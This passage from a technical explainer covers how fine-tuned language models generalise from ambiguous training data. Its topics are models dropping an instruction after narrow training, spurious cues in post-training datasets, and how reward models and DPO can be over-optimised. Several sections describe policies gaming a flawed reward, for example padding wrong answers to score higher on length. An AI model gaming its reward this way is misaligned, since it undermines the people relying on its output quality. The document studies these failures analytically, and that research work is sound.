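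To test whether the flag itself was responsible, the researchers rewrote these prompts as direct requests, so that the training prompts asked for one style and the test prompts asked for the other. Switches became much rarer. The comparison is fairly clean because they had written the flag prompts for an earlier project, before they suspected that flags were special. The elephants and cats example shows the same pattern. With direct requests, the model still mentioned cats when asked to. In the companion note's version, a flag of 0 meant elephants and a flag of 1 meant cats, and after training with the flag at 0, the model mentioned elephants whether the flag was 0 or 1.

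One reason may be that the training and test prompts in a flag experiment share all their instructions and differ in only one or two tokens, so whatever the model learns to do after the training prompt is likely to carry over to the test prompt. In a small experiment on inoculation prompting, where the training prompt openly requests an unwanted behaviour, rewording the test prompt was enough to reduce the carry-over from a flag. The researchers advise flag users to try paraphrases too, since a flag can make a behaviour look easier to change than it is.

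The researchers added a warning to some direct requests, saying that other prompts might ask for a different style but that this one did not. They had expected the warning to make switches more common, but it made practically no difference.

### Variety within the training data

When the tags in the training data were English, French and German, the model kept using the tag, even though Spanish never appeared. These examples ruled out the simplest way of ignoring the tag, which is to always use one language. They did not remove the underdetermination, because the model could also have fit them by learning to follow the tag except when the tag was Spanish.

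The training values had to produce substantially different responses. When the three values were English, British English and Scottish English, the model answered in some form of English when the tag was Spanish, probably because a model can predict most of the training text well without distinguishing between the three.

Unrelated variety did not help in the same way. The switches still occurred when ordinary instruction-following examples made up 90% of the training data. The switches usually took more steps in total, but fewer of the examples on which the two behaviours coincide. General practice at following instructions apparently does little to keep a model following one particular instruction that never varies.

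### Three explanations and their problems

The researchers first considered *regularisation*, meaning any pressure towards smaller weights. In linear regression, a penalty on the weights removed the effect of the constant input. A flag that is always 0 resembles that input, so the part of the network that reads the flag may weaken. But fine-tuning on cake recipes also leaves much of the network unused, and most of the unused part survives. One commenter asked whether a model trained on history facts in capital letters would learn to write everything in capitals before it forgot its science facts. Regularisation alone gives no reason to expect the capitals to come first.

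Another idea is that the model learns the new behaviour because it saves work. If every tag specifies English, the model can always answer in English without processing the tag. If the tags specify several languages, it has to process the tag anyway, so ignoring a Spanish tag would not save that work. This fits the results with varied tags well, but it is hard to say what counts as work. The model is learning to predict the exact words of GPT-4o-mini, and nobody can say in advance whether ignoring the tag makes that easier. The researchers also have no account of how a preference for less work would arise inside the network.

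The third explanation replaces "work" with a measurable quantity, the training loss. Perhaps the original model would predict the training responses better without the language instruction in the prompt. For example, an instruction not to use capitals might occasionally prompt the model to use them. Training would then reduce the loss by making the model behave as if the instruction were absent, and the model would keep doing so at test time. But this can't explain the switches under self-distillation, because the loss on a model's own samples is, on average, lowest when the model doesn't change. The researchers also found no strong relation between the shape of the loss curve and whether the model switched.

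Their best guess is that no short theory covers all the cases, because small changes in wording can reverse the outcome. That seems right for the elephants and plants, but it may be too pessimistic for the flags and the varied tags, where the pattern was fairly regular.

### Does the training merely erode instruction-following?

In nearly all of these settings, the new behaviour is disobeying the prompt. Another commenter therefore suggested that further training simply makes models worse at following instructions in general. The commenter cited an experiment by Thinking Machines in which Qwen3-32B scored lower on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, after fine-tuning on its own outputs. Random variation in the first few training steps moves the model slightly away from the one that generated the data. The data then stay fixed while the model keeps changing, so even self-distillation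 gradually becomes off-policy.

MMLU is a weak check against this because its multiple-choice questions require hardly any instruction-following. In reply, the researchers also required a model to keep more than 90% of its original performance on olympiad problems, which need long reasoning, and on FollowBench, which tests instruction-following. Their main conclusions held. Self-distillation looked better than before because it damaged other abilities less than imitating another model did.

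A model that passes this test but ignores the language tag half the time has lost its ability to follow that one instruction far more than its ability to follow instructions in general. General erosion also doesn't explain why three languages in the tag should protect a fourth, and the commenter agreed that it can't explain the switches under reinforcement learning. It may still contribute to some of the off-policy results. The failure of instruction-following examples to prevent switches doesn't rule this out, because the examples came from other sources and training on them could cause erosion too.

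The companion note tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001 and found that high ones were disproportionately effective. In some settings, even 60 times as many steps would not be enough for a switch at a tenth of the rate, and in a few, even 500 times as many would not be enough. High rates also damaged other abilities in many settings, but the damage seems to have been shallow. In the elephant experiment, ten training steps, each on four olympiad solutions, restored most of the lost performance, and the model largely kept its new behaviour.

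*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* looks at that damage more closely. Models trained to imitate another model's chat responses mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some became much worse at mathematics that needs long reasoning, even when the teacher was the stronger model. The paper suggests that the student picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. A little training on ordinary chat responses from the student's original version usually restored its performance, although the chats were unrelated to the test problems.

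In one of the experiments there, the model's behaviour depended on a marker in the system prompt, which is almost the reverse of ignoring a flag. The training data contained two modes, marked A and B, and only mode B used the other model's responses. The trained model reasoned worse in mode B and normally in mode A. Each marker had appeared in training with a different kind of response, so using the marker helped the model fit the training data.

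### Making one behaviour depend on another

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a case in which training changes a model's behaviour without removing the ability. They first fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answers correctly when the prompt begins "Distribution: A" and refuses when it begins "Distribution: B". Bob does the opposite. The questions are the same under both labels, and after fine-tuning the model chose each name about half the time.

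Next came reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, with a reward for correct answers and none for using either name.

| Label on the question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A (used in training) | 40% | 63% |
| B (not used) | 40% | 0% |

Answering correctly under both labels would have fit the training data, but the model always acted as Alice and refused every question labelled B. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The original Gemma already scored about 65% on these questions, so the training taught the model which character to play rather than any new science.

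To explain this, Barzdukas and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies with adjustable weights wᵢ. If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ on the training prompts, the mixture earns R = Σwᵢrᵢ. With the weights written as a softmax of scores ηᵢ, so that wᵢ is proportional to e^(ηᵢ), gradient ascent on R gives

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-R).$$

Policies that earn less than the best one lose their weight over time. If policies i and j tie for the best reward r*, then

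$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)\,(r^*-R),$$

so the one that started with more weight pulls further ahead for as long as some worse policy remains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, for example, the first policy gains on the second although both are perfect in training.

This may partly explain why reinforcement learning caused fewer switches in the two-behaviour experiments. If the old and new behaviours both earn the full reward and the model does little else, R is already close to r* and the weights hardly change. The idealised model can't account for the switches that did occur, because it holds the policies fixed and real training can change them. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately created the link between the names and the refusals, so their result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

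### Accidental patterns in post-training data

Training data can fit two behaviours without anyone designing them to. The fine-tuning and preference data for a chat model combine many datasets, and each may pair a desired behaviour with an irrelevant feature of the prompts. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) call the result *chunky* because the model learns when to use a behaviour from separate chunks of data.

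Their oddest example is from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When they asked it "Is 2+5=7?" 20 times, it said no every time. In response to a similar question, it called 5+8=13 incorrect and then gave the correct answer as 5+8=13, so ignorance of arithmetic was not the problem. Small changes in wording had large effects:

| Question | Answered "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
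| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |

Murray and colleagues found no clear rule behind these differences. They also did not trace the failure to any training data, so a chunky dataset is only a plausible cause.

Tülu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers have published all its post-training data. One of its datasets, with about 11,000 prompts, teaches the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of these prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correct the mistake. These examples fit the rule "reject false claims about inventors", but they also fit the rule "reject any question of the form 'When did X invent Y?'". Tülu 3 learned something close to the second rule. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly replied that he had not invented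 it.

To check the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. Wrong rejections became rarer both when they removed examples of false inventions and when they added correctly answered questions about real ones. Every version still rejected over 90% of false inventions. Removing the rest of the push-back dataset also made wrong rejections rarer, so examples in other formats had made the model more inclined to contradict people.

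A pattern of this kind can lower test scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other mathematics data. The dataset's responses often use a Python library for algebra, which Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used the library 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it made up the library's output and was often wrong.

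Later training did not reliably correct such habits. Murray and colleagues followed several through Tülu 3's preference training and reinforcement learning. Some became stronger and others weakened, but in general they did not disappear. The versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters had them too. Longer prompts weakened the habits. For the invention questions, even a few examples of the unwanted rejections, placed before the question, made the model reject true inventions less often, perhaps because the training examples had no text before them.

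### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

Models can also learn to rely on grammar as an irrelevant cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models to complete sentences with facts, such as which country a place belongs to. Each kind of fact had its own *syntactic template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The sentences all stated vaguely that one thing was associated with another, so the wording gave no hint of geography or music. The researchers then tested the models on the same facts in other sentences, including some with templates from a different subject.

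| Sentence (7B model) | Usual template | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 49% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 75% | 63% |

The fall from 92% to 51% shows that the model had not simply memorised which names go together. When a sentence about Catalonia used the template for stating what kind of thing something is, the model completed it with "province" instead of "Spain". Shaib and colleagues count this as an error, but the sentence was too vague to show which fact they wanted. In training, the subject and the template had always indicated the same answer, so no example showed which one the model should follow when they conflicted.

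The fine-tuned models got only 22% right at this size when random words filled the usual template, so grammar alone was a weak cue and the words also had to make some sense. The paper's most striking example, in which a model answered the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" with "France", is therefore not typical. The 90% for antonyms is also less surprising given that one of the antonym sentences says a place is thought to "lack a superficial detachment" from its country, where the two reversals roughly cancel out.

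Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. In labelling the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69% on templates they classed as familiar and 36% on the others. They caution that they don't know whether GPT-4o had trained on this dataset. Another problem is that they classed a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording. Any model sensitive to phrasing would do worse on the other templates, whatever the reason for its sensitivity. The fine-tuning experiment is much better evidence because the researchers decided which templates went with which facts.

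## What reward models learn from compared responses

In preference training, developers often train a *reward model* on the labelled pairs of responses, which scores any response. They then train a *policy*, the language model that writes the responses, to score highly. The pairs cover a tiny fraction of what a policy could write, so many scoring functions fit them equally well.

### From comparisons to scores

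Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores affects which response an annotator chooses:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability of the labels,

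$$L(r)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),$$

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. If one response leads by 2, the loss on that pair is 0.13 when the annotator chose it and 2.13 when the annotator chose the other.

Now add a constant c(x) to the score of every response to the prompt x. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows, the constant cancels:

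$$[r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Scores of 103 and 101 therefore fit exactly as well as 3 and 1. The added constant does no harm when a policy chooses between responses to the same prompt, but it means that a score is not an absolute grade. If several reward models are combined and each has its own constant, the median of their scores is meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set the constant by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair.

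### Quality or length

Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the ranking of responses, but there is a larger ambiguity about what the score measures. Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue and annotators compare four responses, A to D. They care only about quality, but the better responses also happen to be longer.

| Response | Words | Quality score | Length score (words ÷ 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
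| A | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| E (never compared) | 200 | 1 | 10 |

The two scores give the same differences on all six pairs among A, B, C and D, so they have the same loss however many annotators take part. Any weighted average of the two fits equally well.

Response E repeats A's wrong explanation until it fills 200 words. E has a 5% chance of beating D under the quality score and a 99.8% chance under the length score. The data don't include a comparison of D with E, though a single one would almost settle which score is right.

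A linear reward model trained on quality and length, with both weights starting at zero, would give each a weight of one half, as in the regression with two equal inputs. It would score E at 5.5 and D at 4, so a weight of one half on length is enough to rank E, the padded wrong answer, above D.

In real data, such features are usually correlated, but not perfectly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, studied this using UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses have separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They labelled pairs of responses with a fixed formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and hid the ratings from the reward model. They then built training sets that varied in how strongly the two ratings were correlated.

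| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the ratings conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are probably harder whatever the training data, because the two ratings partly cancel and leave a smaller difference. But the training data explain the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%, which barely shows in ordinary test accuracy. If the rating differences follow a normal distribution, only 14% of pairs conflict at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 50% at zero correlation. The gap is due to limited sample size, so enough data would close it. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation is 0.63.

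### Two objectives that never conflict

The same paper studies what happens when the data contain no conflicting examples. Chat services often collect preferences from users who write their own prompts, and what a user wants can affect both the prompt and the choice of response. For example, medical experts may ask about niche topics and prefer answers full of jargon. The data then don't show how an expert would judge an answer to an everyday question.

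Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a dataset in two parts. One part has requests for assistance, with responses that annotators judged on helpfulness. The other has prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour, with responses judged on harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels to each part for the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the objective matched the type of prompt, and test on examples where the two did not match. Every reward model received the objective as an input.

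They compared three designs. The basic design took both the objective and the text as input. The "multihead" design computed one shared representation of the text and gave each objective its own scoring network. The "adversarial" design also trained the representation to contain as little information as possible about which objective applied.

| Training examples where objective matched prompt type | Basic | Multihead | Adversarial |
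|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

The table shows accuracy on the conflicting examples, where guessing would score 50%. With no conflicting examples in training, all three designs scored just below 55%, compared with 64–68% on matching examples. In that training data, the objective input was redundant because the prompt already indicated which kind of judgement to expect.

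The better designs helped only when the data contained some conflicts. At 90% matching, the adversarial design beat the basic one by three points, but at 100% it was slightly worse. Adding conflicting examples to go from 100% to 50% matching lowered accuracy on matching examples by only two or three points. The exact figures may not carry over to other reward models, since the labels for conflicting examples were synthetic and the researchers trained only small networks on top of a frozen language model.

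### What optimisation does to a wrong score

A reward model that overrates response E does little damage while nobody writes responses like E. Training the policy changes that. The usual objective is a high average score minus β times the KL divergence from the *reference model*, the policy's starting point. For a fixed prompt, the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

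Suppose the reference model writes E 1% of the time and divides the rest equally among A, B, C and D. Optimising the length score then gives these results:

| Policy | Probability of E | Average length score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| β = 4 | 6% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| β = 2 | 27% | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| β = 1 | 91% | 9.4 | 1.2 |

Mild optimisation improves quality, because most of the probability moves from A and B towards C and D, where length is a good guide. Stronger optimisation moves probability to E, and quality falls sharply while the length score keeps rising. A test on fresh pairs from the reference model would give little warning of this, because only 2% of those pairs would include E.

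Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, called this decline in the true objective *overoptimisation* and measured it. Because collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of responses. They trained a "proxy" reward model on those labels, then optimised the proxy score while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, both with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n*, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

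For reinforcement learning, the curve they fitted is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and of its dataset. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits policies trained without a separate reward model.

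### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the reference model satisfies

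$$\text{gain}\;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The K term limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance from the reference model. The other term arises because M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, and choosing any other response gains nothing on average, since the data carry no information about it. The best strategy is to pick the best relevant response among those compared, and the maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 ln N). If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

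To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but √(ln M) fitted the larger proxies' results better.

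The fit supports the curve's shape more than the reasoning behind it, which assumes that rewards are independent. If they were, a reward model could not generalise from compared responses to similar ones. But the proxies must have generalised in the experiment, because all the test prompts were new. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, from two to 1,000, so the curve may partly reflect the benefit of more varied prompts.

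### Reward models that disagree after optimisation

Real preference data has no true quality scores to check a reward model against, but researchers can compare several reward models trained on the same pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. On new pairs of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

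The reward models disagreed much more about the responses that optimisation selected. When one model chose the best of n responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choices significantly lower than it did. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings of the policy's outputs also diverged during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

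Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more with each other, and tended to overrate the same responses.

Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. Suppose each model's error on a response is a shared part b plus an independent part with standard deviation s. The average of n models then has error b plus noise with standard deviation s/√n. With five models, the noise is 45% of its original size. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as the ensemble grows, the optimised policy approaches the one that is best for the average reward, even if that average is biased.

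Eisenstein and colleagues found both effects in practice. They used a larger reward model to judge how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the original policy. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so these figures may be too favourable.

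All the models shared some errors, and the ensembles did not remove them. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data for a helpful assistant were lists, but roughly half of the policy's outputs were lists after reinforcement learning against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred ones in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries with few numbers. In the earlier example, averaging five reward models that all measure length would still put E first.

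Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning, but a score they agree on can still be wrong. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) measures how useful the warning is, using five models trained to compare two responses and estimate which one people would prefer, with a language model providing the labels. On the tenth of new pairs where the models disagreed least, the ensemble was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 59.4% on the tenth where they disagreed most.

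They then trained two policies to find the ensemble's weak points. One wrote a response, and the other wrote an alternative designed to make the ensemble's models disagree with each other. Average disagreement nearly tripled. The researchers flagged pairs with more disagreement than 90% of the untrained policies' pairs, which caught 49.2% of the ensemble's mistakes on the trained policies' pairs. In the remaining mistakes, the models were wrong without disagreeing enough to be flagged. The ensemble was wrong on 19.4% of the trained policies' pairs, compared with 34.3% of the untrained policies' pairs, so more disagreement did not mean more error.

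### Scores read from the policy itself

The way a reward model computes its score also affects how it generalises. An *explicit* reward model has a separate scoring head. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers h(x, y), called the hidden representation, and the head takes a weighted sum of them. An *implicit* reward model has no such head, and its score comes from the probabilities that a language model π gives to responses:

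$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y),\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the implicit score into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the trained reward model is also the policy.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models on chat, instruction and summary data. On new pairs from the training distribution, the two were about equally accurate, with explicit models ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, explicit models were ahead in more than 90% of experiments. The implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average across five kinds of distribution shift, and 7% lower in the worst case.

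Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain the difference by working out what one training step does to the score of a response outside the data. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit model, a step on one pair then changes only the weights u, and the score of a new response with representation h changes by

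$$\Delta r=\eta\,g\;h\cdot(h^+-h^-),$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses, η is the learning rate, and g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice. This is the same kind of spillover as in linear regression. A new response gains if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response, whatever words it contains. Since representations largely reflect meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer should gain too.

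The implicit model is easiest to follow with one-token responses. Suppose the data prefer "Yes" to "No" and the test compares "Sure" with "Nope". A language model stores a vector U for each token and gives token y a probability proportional to e^(U_y·h), where h now represents the prompt alone. The common factor cancels in the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x)}{\pi(\text{No}\mid x)}=(U_{\text{Yes}}-U_{\text{No}})\cdot h .$$

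Each step therefore moves U_Yes towards h and U_No away from it, and changes no other vector. "Sure" and "Nope" start with equal scores, and their scores stay equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen tokens is exactly 50% in this setting, counting ties as half right. An explicit model trained on the same data can rank unseen tokens correctly if its representations are well organised.

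With longer responses, the result can be worse than a tie, since training can lower the implicit score of a paraphrase of the preferred response and raise that of a paraphrase of the rejected one. The change in a response's score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from that response and one from the training pair. Matching tokens have positive coefficients, but different tokens can have negative ones, particularly when each is likely in the other's place, because raising the probability of one word leaves less for its alternatives.

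### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

To check this prediction, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. In this and all later experiments, they trained the whole network, including its representations. Both kinds of model scored 100% on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, which means they almost always preferred the responses that disagreed.

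The differences were smaller with ordinary preference data. The next table gives averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the models trained on chat data, the "new wording" tests used responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the "new domain" tests used mathematics and code. For the models trained on mathematics, the "new wording" tests used a different set of mathematics problems, and the "new domain" tests used chat and code.

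| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better on new wording in both settings, as the theory predicts. They also did better on new chat pairs from the training distribution, where Lin and colleagues had found no difference. Razin and colleagues suggest that new chat responses resemble paraphrases, since they have much in common with the training responses but use different words.

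The result was different when the domain changed. After training on chat, the implicit models were ten points ahead of the explicit ones on mathematics and code, and scored higher there than on chat. After training on mathematics, both kinds scored close to chance in new domains. The theory doesn't predict the implicit models' lead after chat training, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause open. Reliance on particular words is therefore only one of the differences between the two kinds of model, and "explicit models generalise better" is too broad a conclusion.

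### Does the implicit model fail because it has to write?

According to an earlier explanation, an implicit reward model seems to need to learn to write correct answers as well as recognise them, because raising a correct answer's score means raising its probability. It should therefore do worse than an explicit reward model on tasks where writing a correct answer is harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues show that the premise is false. The score depends on the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, which can be large even when the new probability is tiny. A model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = β, a model can go from writing a correct answer once in a trillion attempts to 2.7 times in a trillion and still rank every correct answer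 above every incorrect one.

They tested this on *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every network. Starting from Pythia-1B, a small language model, they trained both kinds of reward model on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, the implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. When the researchers asked the implicit model to write routes, it produced no valid ones, even for the networks in its training data.

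They also ruled out two smaller differences between the designs as causes of the gap. An implicit score uses the representation at every token, whereas the usual explicit score uses only the last. An implicit score also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Neither training explicit models on every token nor removing the reference model from the implicit score closed the gap.

Ranking accuracy on fixed pairs only indirectly measures how good a policy the scores will produce. Lin and colleagues also tested the policies, in a small experiment with Gemma 2B. They trained it with DPO, sampled new responses from it, labelled these with either an explicit or an implicit reward model, and trained it again. The policy began with a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with explicit reward model labels and 11.1% with implicit ones.

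## Direct preference optimisation and the responses nobody compared

A wrong score from a separate reward model does no harm until someone trains a policy against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the policy's own probabilities as the scores, so if the score for a response nobody compared is wrong, the policy is already too likely or too unlikely to write that response.

### From a reward objective to a loss on pairs

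Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective as reward-model training, the average reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, which the notation leaves out, this is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

The first step is to find the best policy for a given reward. Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the bracket equals −β times the logarithm of π(y) divided by π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β). The products π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β) are positive but usually don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum Z gives a proper distribution,

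$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Z does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one with zero KL divergence from π*, which is π* itself.

The second step solves the formula for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z .$$

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum covers every possible response. But β ln Z is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of π*. For one comparison, the loss is then

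$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\Big).$$

Training on this loss needs no separate reward model and no new samples from the policy. But the derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, and Rafailov and colleagues also assume that the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

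### Three responses and one comparison

Collecting the logarithms shows how the loss depends on the policy:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\ln\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\rho}\Big)^{\beta}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)},\quad \rho_{\mathrm{ref}}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)} .$$

The loss depends on the probabilities of the two compared responses only through their ratio ρ. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number therefore leaves the loss unchanged, however the remaining probability is spread over other responses.

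Suppose there are three possible responses, β is 0.1, and annotators have compared only responses 1 and 2, preferring response 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Ratio of 1 to 2 | Loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 89 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Policy B | 0.089 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 89 | 0.49 | 1.86 |

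Policy B gives response 3 nine times out of ten, although nobody has judged it. More labels for the same pair would not help. If 61% of annotators preferred response 1, a ratio of 89 would minimise the average loss, and both policies would have that ratio.

The KL penalty does not rule out policy B, because the derivation already includes the penalty in the scores. Every policy is optimal for the rewards implied by its own probabilities. Policy B is optimal if response 3 deserves a reward 0.38 higher than response 1, and policy A is optimal if response 3 deserves a reward 0.07 lower than response 1, but the comparison is consistent with both.

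A separate reward model fitted to this pair could also overrate response 3 by 0.38, and optimising its score would then lead to policy B. The reward model scores the text of response 3 by generalising from the compared responses, and reinforcement learning then applies the KL penalty to responses the policy has just written. In DPO, by contrast, the probability of response 3 changes only as a side effect of training on the other two.

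### The 2024 counterexample

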